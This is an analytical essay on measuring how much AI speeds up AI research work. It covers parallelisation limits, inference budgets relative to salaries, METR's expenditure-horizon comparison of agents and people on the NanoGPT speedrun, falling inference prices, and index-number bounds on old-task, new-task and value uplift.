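Trammell goes further and proposes a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. In his model, effective research input is limited by the number of researchers or by the "parallelisation technology" for dividing and recombining their work, whichever is scarcer. Beyond the ceiling, more researchers add nothing until the technology improves. He cites Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents coordinate on a project, as an example of this technology.

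Copies of an AI may divide work better than people do. Trammell notes that they can start with identical knowledge of a project and share code and experiment logs without years of training. He expects that switching from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time gain. This would not change the λ in the definition of a parallel speedup, because the extra staff in that definition are human. Estimating how much a million AI copies would contribute requires a separate exponent for AIs.

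Trammell says researchers have barely studied these limits. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, with the same starting point and the same amount of time. Researchers could then separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

Some published exponents look like λ but measure something else. Kwa's forecasting model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), raises labour to a power between roughly 0.1 and 0.35, which also reflects how much research depends on compute. The equivalent power in Davidson and Houlden's model is 0.3, the product of λ and labour's exponent. Entering 0.3 in the conversion table would treat the limit set by compute as a loss from working in parallel.

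### AI that does 90% of the work

In METR's simpler model, AI performs a share f of the tasks, so quickly that nobody has to wait for it, and people move to the remaining tasks. Each remaining task then gets 1/(1−f) times as many people. If AI does 90% of the tasks, the speedup is tenfold in the sense that each remaining task gets ten times as many people.

This is a parallel speedup of ten, which is a serial speedup of only about 3.2 if λ is 0.5. Kwa assumed AI could automate 25% to 50% of AI research and development in January 2026. That gives a parallel speedup of 1.33 to 2, or a serial speedup of 1.15 to 1.41 at the same λ.

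Amdahl's law correctly gives a tenfold serial speedup if each researcher works alone through projects of ten equal steps and AI does nine of the steps instantly. Each project then takes a tenth of the time. The tenfold figure would be wrong if nine tenths of the staff wrote code while the rest designed experiments. If AI took over the coding and the coders became designers, the company would have ten times as many designers, but each design would take as long as before. Most companies probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

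When AI does 90% of the work, even a parallel speedup of ten follows only if the 90% is a share of the time people would have spent on the same work without AI. Published shares of AI-written code don't measure that, because some of the code is for Cadillac tasks, which nobody would have done by hand. If AI added 900 hours of worthless work to 100 hours of useful work by staff, it would do 90% of the work and leave the company no better off.

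People also spend time telling AIs what to do and checking the results. Redwood Research's post notes that it is unclear how to count the time people spend gaining the context they need to instruct an AI. If an engineer hands 36 hours of her 40-hour week to an AI but spends six hours briefing it and checking its work, the same work takes her ten hours, so she is four times faster. Without the briefing and checking, it would take her four hours, and she would be ten times faster.

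### How much help a lead can direct

Greenblatt asked a veteran software engineer to imagine nearly free junior hires who worked ten times faster and at all hours. Greenblatt thought a tenfold acceleration was pretty plausible with many copies of these hires. The engineer doubted that experts could direct so much help, and had also warned that they might lose touch with routine work.

The engineer replied that creating tasks and evaluating results would overwhelm him. Junior developers had often helped him, but managing them had also often been more work than the job itself. They were competent, but they didn't understand the situation well enough to make good choices, and he found that understanding hard to pass on. He didn't think any team he had led as sole technical lead had been more than about five times as productive as he was alone, even when many of its members were senior.

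If a lead needs 12 minutes, for example, to brief and review a job that would take her an hour, she can direct at most five such jobs an hour, however many assistants she has and however fast they work. She can direct more only if each job needs less of her attention, or if someone else can brief and review the assistants.

Greenblatt said his own experience was pretty similar, but he expected this to change with AI. A lead with a vast supply of labour can be pickier and have the assistants do much more of the work of understanding the situation. She could also spend a month training one AI and then copy it, which no manager can do with a junior hire. A company might train a system on its own code and infrastructure, so that the system would only need to learn the details of each project.

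Each of these would save some of the lead's 12 minutes. If she needed only three minutes per job, she could handle up to twenty jobs an hour. The engineer also allowed that research might differ from his own work on production code, where a mediocre contribution causes trouble for years, while code for an experiment may only have to show whether an idea is promising. Greenblatt thought this difference was probably fairly important but wasn't sure.

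The engineer was also unsure whether the company would become ten times as productive or would just be able to dismiss its junior staff. He thought this depended partly on whether the juniors could learn to manage AIs. If they can, the company will have many more leads, instead of relying on the same few people to do the briefing and reviewing.

### Counting better workers

A quality-adjusted workforce weights each worker by how much someone of that skill contributes. In a rough estimate for human staff, Greenblatt guessed that the number of employees improving large language models had roughly tripled each year, but that their average quality had fallen, so the adjusted workforce had only about doubled. He then raised 2 to the power of 0.7 to account for the diminishing returns of adding people in parallel, which gave 1.6 times as much effective labour each year.

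A weighted count of staff could also include AIs, if someone could find the right weights. It is hard to choose a weight for an AI that knows more than any human but is worse than a junior employee at judging research directions, and that has the same blind spots as all its copies.

The obvious way to weight people is by their wages. If employers pay for what workers contribute, an engineer on twice the median salary counts as two median engineers. An AI has no salary, and its price depends on chip costs and competition between sellers. If the price halved, the AI's weight would halve too, for the same work. The company could ask what it would pay a person with the same abilities, but nobody with those abilities has ever been on the job market. Prices would also overvalue redundant copies, since the hundredth copy costs as much as the first even if it only repeats the same mistakes.

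Weights based on output avoid the need for a salary. Davidson and Houlden use a version of this when they convert better AI into more copies of the old AI. If an improvement speeds up progress as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count it as one doubling. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of training is worth about two such doublings, or four times as many copies. They base this on small machine learning experiments, which suggested about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity, which suggested about 2.5.

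But the hard-case AI would have a different weight for each task. It might do as much work as 20 engineers when adapting unfamiliar code, but less than one engineer when planning next quarter's research. A single weight would be valid only for a fixed mix of tasks, and the mix will change as staff give the AI more of the tasks it does well.

Blind spots are another reason a team's output can't be inferred from one worker's. Suppose each reviewer misses a certain flaw 30% of the time. Three independent reviewers would all miss it 2.7% of the time. If the reviewers are copies that fail on the same cases, they all miss it 30% of the time, however many there are. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He considers the lack of diversity among today's AIs a severe limitation, but expects developers to eventually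 make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

The third way to set the weights is to count how many median engineers the company could do without because it has the AI. This is easier to picture, and it tests the AIs as a group, so it accounts for copies that duplicate one another's work. But the answer depends on who leaves. The AI might replace 200 people who write code to a specification but none of the five who decide what to build. The AI's breadth of knowledge is also hard to count this way, because no median engineer has it.

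AI's poor judgement may be temporary. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that built the AI Futures Model, reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste. The test used tasks with verifiable answers, so it is weaker evidence about choices that take a year to prove right or wrong.

### Average and excellent researchers

Davidson and Houlden expect the best human researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones. In the AI Futures Model, research effort equals the rate of experiments times research taste, and its developers now estimate that a top researcher's taste is about four times the median. Under Davidson and Houlden's exponents, a company would need about 100 times as many median researchers to match a staff of researchers who all had top-level taste, because 100^0.3 is about 4.

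That figure is finite only because, in the formula, enough people can make up for any lack of quality. This is reasonable if good ideas are partly a matter of luck. If each average researcher has a one in a thousand chance of finding the right approach, at least one of several thousand will probably find it. But somebody has to recognise that approach, which also takes taste, so the company may still need the excellent researcher it was trying to do without.

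Substituting more staff for better staff is less reasonable if an idea requires one person to understand several difficult things at once. One contributor to an online discussion of AI progress imagined a smart human who could memorise and understand the whole internet, and argued that this person might find it easy to solve problems that look nearly impossible to any group of ordinary humans. Dividing the reading among a million people would not help, because the insight comes from one person understanding all of it.

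If no number of average researchers can match one excellent researcher, the excellent researcher has no finite weight in a quality-adjusted headcount. The company can still rank its staff, but it can't count one employee as 50 others. An evaluator would then have to report quality separately from the amount of labour, as the AI Futures Model does with taste.

Even a separate measure of taste needs a rule for combining the taste of different researchers. The AI Futures Model averages taste over the remaining researchers, so if three in a thousand have 3.7 times the median taste, they account for only about 1% of the total. Kwa objected that the best researchers contribute more than this because they set the direction for everyone else. One of the model's developers agreed that a different rule would be better, but said they hadn't had time to add one.

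There may be a serial speedup that is equivalent to having better staff even when no increase in headcount is. An average researcher with ten years on a problem can learn more from failures, and build further on what she learns, than ten average researchers with a year each. Whether she would eventually match an excellent colleague depends on how far time can make up for talent. Greenblatt found it implausible that one average researcher working 16 times faster could match OpenAI's research staff, but very slightly plausible that someone as good as OpenAI's best could do so at that speed.

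## How much inference compute the AI may use

An AI that fails at a task on its first attempt may succeed if it gets a thousand attempts, but each attempt costs money. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) mentions that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles. Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example in which the first AI that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 to do it. In both cases the AI can do the task, but a company would want to know the price before handing over the work.

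A commenter on *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* made the same point about AIs that need an "obscene" amount of computing to succeed. The commenter added that the gap between what an AI can do at a reasonable cost and at an absurd cost may stay small, because tasks that once cost an absurd amount become affordable with each new model. A review of capability metrics by METR (2026) offers some support, citing a finding by McFadyen and colleagues that newer models improve mainly by completing more tasks, more reliably, rather than by using less compute. A reported speedup still needs a stated compute budget, because the speedup depends on how much AI help staff can afford across all their work.

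### A budget equal to salaries

Greenblatt's definition allows the company to spend as much on inference as it spends on salaries. A company with 1,000 staff, each costing an assumed $1 million a year in total, could therefore spend $1 billion a year on inference, or about $4,000 per employee per working day. The median OpenAI researcher was using roughly $600 of AI a day in late August 2026, so typical use there was probably far below the limit.

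The same $1 billion would pay for another 1,000 staff. If the parallelisation exponent is 0.5, doubling the staff is as good as a serial labour speedup of 1.41, so an AI that needs the whole budget to provide a speedup of 1.3 is a worse purchase than more people. Its speedup is still 1.3, because the speedup is defined by how useful the AI is at that budget, not by whether the money was well spent. Greenblatt also doesn't specify whether the imaginary company with fast staff has an extra $1 billion to spend on something else. If it does, the AI has to be more useful to match it.

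"Salaries" could mean base pay or the full cost of employing someone, including shares and benefits. If only $400,000 of each employee's $1 million is salary, the inference budget falls to $400 million. The price of inference is also ambiguous, because an AI company runs its own models and can count their use at list price or at cost. If it charges customers twice what a model costs to run, counting at cost doubles the amount of AI its staff may use.

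By some estimates, $1 million per employee is more than anyone could use on routine work. Redwood Research estimates that current frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as humans on tasks long enough that the models succeed only half the time. At that price, $1 million covers work that would occupy about 33 people, before accounting for failed attempts. Few employees could brief and check that many assistants, so much of the money would go to extra attempts and harder problems.

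The philosopher Toby Ord has asked whether AI will stay this cheap relative to people. If the tasks AIs can do become three times longer each year and the cost of doing them also triples, AI still costs the same fraction of a human wage. If the cost grows faster than task length, the best agents become less competitive with people, and some of their apparent progress comes from higher spending. Redwood Research finds that the 3% has not increased as models have improved, which suggests that costs have not outpaced task length so far.

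### Why extra inference adds less

A company can spend more on a problem by letting the AI try again, letting it reason for longer, or running several agents at once.

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. Its chance of at least one success is 65% with ten attempts, 88% with twenty, and 99% with forty, so the last twenty attempts add only 11 percentage points, compared with 65 for the first ten.

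But a company that stops at the first success pays for ten attempts on average, and it can keep solving similar problems at that price. Returns on spending diminish mostly because problems differ in difficulty. The AI solves the easy ones quickly, and the rest need far more attempts. METR's review cites results for AlphaCode, an AI for programming problems, which solved almost nothing on a single try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million, so the last 999,000 retries solved about as many problems as the first thousand.

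More attempts help only if someone can recognise the successful one. METR also cites Brown and colleagues (2024), who found that without an automatic checker, common methods of choosing among an AI's answers stop improving after several hundred attempts. A program can check whether a change makes training faster, but a person would have to read 500 research proposals to judge which is worth six months of work, and that takes up the staff time the AI was meant to save.

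Scores often rise log-linearly with longer reasoning, meaning that each doubling of spending adds about the same number of points. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 then raises the score only about as much as going from $1 to $2. METR cautions that a few extra points can still be very valuable near the top of the scale, because an AI that always succeeds needs much less supervision than one that succeeds 95% of the time.

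Agents working at the same time may also duplicate one another's discoveries, as people do. METR researchers have a simple model of this, in which improvements are like apples on a tree and an agent can reach only the lower branches. A second agent of the same kind finds those branches already picked, so running the agent twice does not double the gain.

### The return on the last dollar

The curve below uses invented numbers for the company with 1,000 staff. Each doubling of the inference budget adds 0.2 to the serial labour speedup.

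```
Serial labour speedup (illustrative)

2.4 |                                               *
2.2 |                       *  <- budget equal to salaries
2.0 |           *
1.8 |     *
1.6 |  *
1.4 | *
1.2 |
1.0 *
    +-----------+-----------+-----------+-----------+
    0          0.5         1.0         1.5         2.0
         Inference budget per year ($ billion)
```

The average return is the total gain divided by the total budget. The marginal return, or the return on the last dollar, is what a little more spending would add. The last column of the table approximates it with the gain from the most recent doubling of the budget.

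| Budget per year | Speedup | Average gain per $100 million | Gain per $100 million in the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 million | 1.6 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| $250 million | 1.8 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| $500 million | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| $1 billion | 2.2 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| $2 billion | 2.4 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The first $500 million of inference doubles the speed of the staff, and the next $500 million raises the speedup only from 2.0 to 2.2, or by 10%. The average return per dollar on the full $1 billion is therefore three times the return on the second half. Someone who knows only the total speedup might overestimate the benefit of buying more.

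The company could have spent that $500 million on 500 more people. The new staff would have to share the first $500 million of inference with their colleagues, which on this curve lowers everyone's speedup to about 1.88. Whether hiring is better than buying more inference depends on the parallelisation exponent, which nobody has measured well. With an exponent of 0.5, the larger staff would still provide 15% more effective labour than before, so hiring is better, but with 0.3 they would provide only 6% more, so the extra inference is better.

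The company could instead spend the money on experiments. Suppose it already spends $2 billion a year on experiment compute, and research output follows the Cobb-Douglas rule with a labour exponent of one third. Raising labour by 10% raises output by about 3%. Spending the same $500 million on experiments raises output by about 16%.

On these assumptions, a sensible company would therefore spend well under $1 billion, and its actual speedup would be lower than the one Greenblatt's definition gives. Both numbers are valid, but a survey of what staff gain from their present AI use measures the speedup at the company's current spending. It is little help in estimating the speedup at a budget equal to salaries unless someone also knows how the speedup changes with spending.

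### Where people overtake agents

METR has compared the returns to spending on people and on AI agents in two evaluations of AI research tasks. For the first, *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues built seven research engineering problems, such as writing faster code for a GPU (the type of chip used to train AI models). They collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. The agents used o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now very old models.

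With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. Most of the agents' solutions were no improvement, but the agents produced and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people did, and a few of their solutions were excellent. For example, both models found solutions to one GPU problem that beat those of all nine experts who tried it.

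The agents and the experts were given equal amounts of time, not money. Wijk and colleagues point out that the agents' tokens (the pieces of text that models process and companies charge for) cost very little compared with human labour. With a budget equal to the experts' pay, the agents could have made many more attempts.

In July 2026, METR (2026) made the comparison in dollars. It proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person below that budget and worse value above it.

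METR tried this out on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on eight GPUs. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. To find out how much work this took, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They recalled spending 142 hours on improvements that totalled 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each percentage point. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind all the records, then raised the model's estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. METR settled on about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1% improvement.

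Then six models worked on the speedrun alone. They started from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026, and each could use 32 GPUs and spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR reran their solutions many times to exclude lucky results. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300.

Opus 4.8 did best, with a horizon of $3,300 and a final improvement of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and an improvement of about 1%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have produced a 4% improvement. The project's maintainer thought only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth keeping, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

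The horizons depend heavily on what human progress costs, which METR regards as very uncertain:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's cost comparison also includes GPU time for the agents but only labour for people. GPU time made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. Including it for people would probably change little, since the two contributors had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records. The agents had 32 GPUs constantly available and ran many experiments, probably wastefully. METR expects that better software around the agents would lower their costs, but doubts that it would change the horizons dramatically or raise the largest improvement the agents could find.

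A company that keeps paying for an agent until the expenditure horizon also stops too late. At $3,300, Opus 4.8 and a person have made the same total progress, but the agent made most of its progress early, and its last dollars added much less than a person's would have. METR therefore describes an earlier stopping point, where spending one more dollar on the agent adds as much progress as spending it on a person. A company that switches to people at that point saves the difference between what the agent cost and what people would have charged for the same progress.

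At $150 an hour, a researcher earns about $300,000 a year, around 90 times the best horizon in the experiment. A company with a budget equal to that salary would waste most of it by running agents on this one problem. It would do better to spread the money over many problems and stop early on each, if it had enough problems whose results were easy to check.

The experiment may underestimate agents. The starting record already included some improvements made by AI, which left fewer for agents to find, and METR had not tested any model newer than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. More importantly, the agents worked alone, whereas Greenblatt's definition is about staff who use AI. Staff who know when to use an agent should outperform both people alone and agents alone. Even an agent with a horizon of zero could make staff faster, for example by writing the code for their ideas.

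### When pay and prices change

If a rival offers the company's staff twice their pay and the company matches the offer, its total salaries rise to $2 billion, so it may now spend $2 billion on inference. On the illustrative curve, the speedup rises from 2.2 to 2.4, though the company has the same people and the same AI. Two laboratories with the same AI but different pay would also get different speedups. Evaluators could avoid this problem by reporting the speedup at several budgets in dollars per employee.

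Cheaper inference also increases the speedup. If the price of the same AI work fell tenfold, $1 billion would buy as much as $10 billion did before, and the speedup would rise from 2.2 to about 2.9 without any improvement in the best model's abilities. How fast this happens depends on how quickly the price of a completed task is falling, and estimates of that differ widely.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running models on several benchmarks by multiplying the tokens used by their price, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They looked mainly at models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Among these, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. After adjusting for competition between sellers and cheaper hardware, they attributed a fall of about a factor of 3 each year to better algorithms.

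Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen even faster, by about 13-fold a year since 2023. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives one of the examples behind this figure. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 per question to score 75% on a set of difficult science questions. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored roughly the same for $0.0004 per question.

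*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen. Of its three estimates of the yearly change, two were increases and one was a decrease, and all were compatible with no change. Zhu has withdrawn a result for completed tasks that appeared in an earlier version of the paper.

Zhu's estimates are not evidence that prices stayed level, because they apply a single measurement of how many tokens each model used, from July or August 2026, to all the earlier months. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest at some score in the data behind Roodman's report, so Zhu considers them unable to test the 13-fold decline. The evidence that the lowest price of reaching a benchmark score fell fast is therefore much stronger than the evidence against it. The decline may not carry over to research work, because developers can tune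 cheap models to well-known benchmarks.

Zhu's results for the price per token are firmer and help explain where the savings come from. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a token from a model of given ability fell by about 40% a year (range 10% to 59%), while the prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all the savings came from new models that were better than older ones at a similar price. A company that kept using one model could buy only slightly more tokens each year with the same budget. To benefit more, it would have to keep switching to newer, cheaper models of the same ability, and Greenblatt's definition doesn't specify whether it may do so.

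The timing of the measurement matters most soon after a release. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Epoch AI found that the cost of matching a new record score falls by about 66% per quarter at first and 32% per quarter after two years. At the initial rate, the cost falls almost ninefold in six months, which is about as long as Greenblatt gives a company to learn to use its AI. Falling costs alone could therefore make the speedup much higher at the end of that period than at the start.

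Companies that always use the best model pay more each year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. On one set of science questions, they associated about half of the improvement in scores with higher spending on inference. A company with a fixed budget can therefore afford fewer hours of the best model for its staff each year, even though the previous year's abilities become almost free.

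If AI replaced a lot of human labour, it could also push wages down and compute prices up. The company's inference budget would then buy less AI, which would make the AI look less useful. For example, if salaries halved and chip prices doubled, the budget would buy a quarter as much AI, and the speedup on the illustrative curve would fall from 2.2 to 1.8.

Greenblatt proposes holding wages and compute prices to their earlier trends, which would prevent this, though someone would have to choose which years' trends to extend. It would not remove the effect of more efficient models, which do the same work with less compute at any chip price.

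## Speedup on old tasks, on new tasks and in value

Staff who get AI do their old work faster and also start doing different work. An engineer who used to set up one experiment a week might now set up ten, and add an interactive chart that she would never have built by hand. The speedup on the work she did before can be much lower than the speedup on the work she does now, and either can differ from the increase in the value of her work. The measured speedup therefore depends on which of these three is used.

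*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), a mathematical note for METR, gives a formula for each answer. It models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to produce the most value. For each kind of task, t is the time one task takes without AI and t′ is the time it takes with AI. The number of these tasks she completes is x without AI and x′ with it. Σ means the sum over all kinds of task.

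Old-task speedup = Σ t x / Σ t′ x

New-task speedup = Σ t x′ / Σ t′ x′

Value uplift = u(x′) / u(x)

The old-task speedup is how many times faster AI makes the tasks a researcher would have chosen without it. The new-task speedup is how many times longer the tasks she now chooses would take without AI. These tasks include everything in her working day, even work she does without AI.

In the third formula, u is the value of a set of completed tasks, such as profit or the number of papers produced. Often nobody can quantify this value, so Cunningham and Whitfill also define value uplift in terms of time. They divide the least time she would need to produce work of a given value without AI by the least time she needs with AI. This definition only requires her to judge whether two sets of tasks are equally valuable.

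Under some assumptions, the three measures always come in the same order:

old-task speedup ≤ value uplift ≤ new-task speedup

### One working day

Suppose an engineer spends four hours coding and four hours in meetings, and each coding job and each meeting takes an hour. AI then makes coding four times faster and leaves meetings unchanged. She still splits her time equally between coding and meetings.

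| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coding jobs she completes | 4 | 16 |
| Meetings she attends | 4 | 4 |
| Hours for the old tasks (4 jobs, 4 meetings) | 8 | 5 |
| Hours for the new tasks (16 jobs, 4 meetings) | 20 | 8 |

The speedup on the old tasks is 8/5, or 1.6, which matches Amdahl's law. The speedup on the new tasks is 20/8, or 2.5. The value uplift depends on how we value the day. If the day's value is the square root of coding jobs times meetings, it rises from 4 to 8, an uplift of 2. Under this rule, splitting time equally between coding and meetings is best at any coding speed, so she has no reason to change her equal split.

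METR gives another example with a wider gap between the speedups, using the same rule for value. An engineer writes documents and pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). A document takes an hour with or without AI, while a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The speedup is 67% (1.67x) on the old tasks and 200% (3x) on the new ones, and value rises by 124% (2.24x).

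The measures move further apart as AI gets faster at its part of the work. For a worker who divides her time equally between two tasks and has this value rule, they are:

| Speed of the task AI helps with | Old-task speedup | Value uplift | New-task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 4 times | 1.6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5 times | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |

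The three measures can differ because AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that a single task accounts for about 70% of the time an average user saves.

The value uplift also depends on how easily one task can replace another. In a draft that preceded the METR notes, Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives a formula for this:

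Value uplift = ((1−s) + s β^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

Here s is the share of her time that the task took before AI, β is how many times faster AI makes it, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. For the engineer whose coding goes four times faster, and who always makes the best use of her day, the results are:

| Elasticity between coding and meetings | Hours she now spends coding | Old-task speedup | Value uplift | New-task speedup |
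|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.78 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| No limit | 8 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In the top row, every coding job needs its own meeting, so faster coding mostly frees up time for more meetings. In the bottom row, code can replace meetings completely, and the engineer stops attending them. The old-task speedup is 1.6 in every row, so an evaluator who measured it perfectly still couldn't tell whether the engineer had become 1.6 or 4 times as productive.

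### Why value lies in between

With AI, the engineer could do her old tasks in five hours, so in a full day she could do 1.6 times as much of everything, or 6.4 coding jobs and 6.4 meetings. If value scales in proportion to the work, that day is worth 1.6 times her old one. She would spend the time differently only if that produced more value, so her value uplift is at least 1.6.

Before she had AI, her new tasks would have taken 20 hours, so in eight hours she could have done two fifths of each, for two fifths of the value. She chose four coding jobs and four meetings instead, so those must have been worth at least that much. The new day is therefore worth at most 2.5 times the old one.

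Economists have used this argument for a century to measure the cost of living. When prices change, people buy different things, so a statistician has to decide whether to price the old basket of goods or the new one. The Laspeyres index compares the cost of the old basket at old and new prices, and the Paasche index does the same for the new basket. In 1924 the Russian economist Konüs worked out how these indexes relate to the true cost of living, meaning the cost of staying equally well off.

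The National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002), a report on the US consumer price index, explains the first half of the result. A shopper with enough money to buy her old basket at the new prices can always stay as well off as before, but she may need less if she switches to things that have become relatively cheap. The Laspeyres index is therefore an upper limit on how much her cost of living has risen.

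In the example of the engineer's day, hours take the place of prices. The time for her old tasks falls from 8 hours to 5, an index of 0.625, and the time for her new tasks falls from 20 hours to 8, an index of 0.4. The reciprocals of these indexes are the two speedups, 1.6 and 2.5. Taking the reciprocal also turns the upper limit on cost into a lower limit on productivity.

The same theory gives an estimate of the value uplift for someone who knows both speedups but not what the work is worth. In *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, Diewert (2021) recommends that, if the two indexes are not too far apart, they be combined by taking their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. For the engineer, the square root of 1.6 × 2.5 is 2, exactly her value uplift. Diewert proves that the method is exact for a family of value rules that includes the square-root rule used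 here. It is less accurate in the lower rows of the last table, where it gives 2.33 instead of 2.5 at an elasticity of 2, and 2.53 instead of 4 in the bottom row.

### When the order fails

The argument holds only if the worker maximises value, knows how much AI speeds up each task, and produces value in proportion to her work. Each of these assumptions can be false.

The engineer might do her old tasks in five hours and relax for the other three. Her old-task speedup would still be 1.6, but she would produce no more value than before. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* treats such on-the-job leisure as a benefit to workers that standard productivity figures miss. Workers may also use the saved time for tasks they find more fulfilling, whether or not these are the most valuable to their employer.

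There is little direct evidence on how much AI changes which tasks people choose. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a paper on European workplaces, cites Humlum and Vestergaard's finding that about 8% of chatbot users in Denmark had entirely new tasks because of AI, and 17% of those whose employers encouraged its use. It also cites an experiment by Dillon and colleagues in which Microsoft's Copilot reduced the time workers spent on email but changed neither the number nor the mix of their tasks. These were office workers using assistants, though, and a coding agent gives a researcher many more new things to try.

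Beliefs matter because people choose tasks according to how much they think AI helps. Someone who wrongly believes that AI is excellent at writing documents may write too many of them. Such mistakes can be large. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by about 40 percentage points. METR adds that people sometimes choose tasks to become more productive later. An engineer may spend a slow week learning to use an agent, and her choices that week would be poor evidence of what AI is worth to her now.

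The order can reverse even for a worker with perfect knowledge if the value of her work doesn't scale in proportion to its amount. Suppose a researcher needs exactly four coding jobs a day to keep her experiments running, and any more code would be worthless. Without AI, each job takes an hour, and she spends the other four hours of her eight-hour day thinking about her results. With AI, the coding takes one hour in total, and she spends the other seven hours thinking, which AI doesn't speed up. Her old tasks go 1.6 times faster, as before. Her new tasks would take 11 hours without AI, so the new-task speedup is only 11/8, or 1.375.

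The time-based definition of value uplift now gives two answers. Matching the value of her old day takes eight hours without AI and five with it, a factor of 1.6. Matching the value of her new day takes 11 hours without AI and eight with it, a factor of 1.375. Cunningham and Whitfill prove that the two answers agree, and equal the ratio of values, if value scales in proportion. Konüs showed that even without that assumption, the true index lies between the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes, whichever is larger, for some standard of living between the old and the new.

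The National Research Council considers proportional scaling unrealistic for households. More than a century of evidence shows that people spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they get richer. Code may resemble food for some researchers, who need a certain amount and then prefer to spend their time on other things.

### Cadillac tasks

Proportional scaling fails in one direction when people have enough of what AI helps them produce faster. In the other direction, they may take up a lot of work that they never thought was worth the time it used to take. The term "Cadillac task" for such work comes from Cunningham's draft, which compares AI to a change that makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota. A buyer who switches to the Cadillac gets a better car, but she hasn't saved the price of a Cadillac, because she would never have paid it.

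An example shows how such tasks distort the new-task speedup. Suppose a chart takes a researcher five hours by hand and one hour with AI. Each month, she would give up at most five hours of other work for the first chart, four for the second, three for the third, two for the fourth and one for the fifth. She therefore makes one chart a month without AI and five with it.

| Chart | Most she would give up for it | Time it takes with AI | Gain |
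|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Second | 4 hours | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Third | 3 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Fourth | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Fifth | 1 hour | 1 hour | 0 hours |

Her true gain is worth ten hours. Counting only the four hours saved on the one chart she used to make understates it, and counting four hours for each of the five charts she makes now gives 20 hours, which overstates it. Cunningham and Whitfill show the same comparison with a demand curve, which plots how many charts she would make depending on how long each one takes. The true gain is an area under the curve, the first count is a smaller rectangle, and the second is a larger one.

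Now suppose each of the five charts is worth at most an hour of her time. She makes none by hand and all five with AI, and she gains nothing. By the new-task count, she still saves 20 hours. If each chart had taken 100 hours by hand, she would save 495. The figure has no limit because it depends on how long the charts would have taken her by hand, and she was never going to make them by hand.

In his draft, Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day using ChatGPT to produce literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours by hand. He appears to do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, a new-task speedup of 2. If the same reviews would have taken 80 hours by hand, the speedup would be about 11, even though he would get the same reviews.

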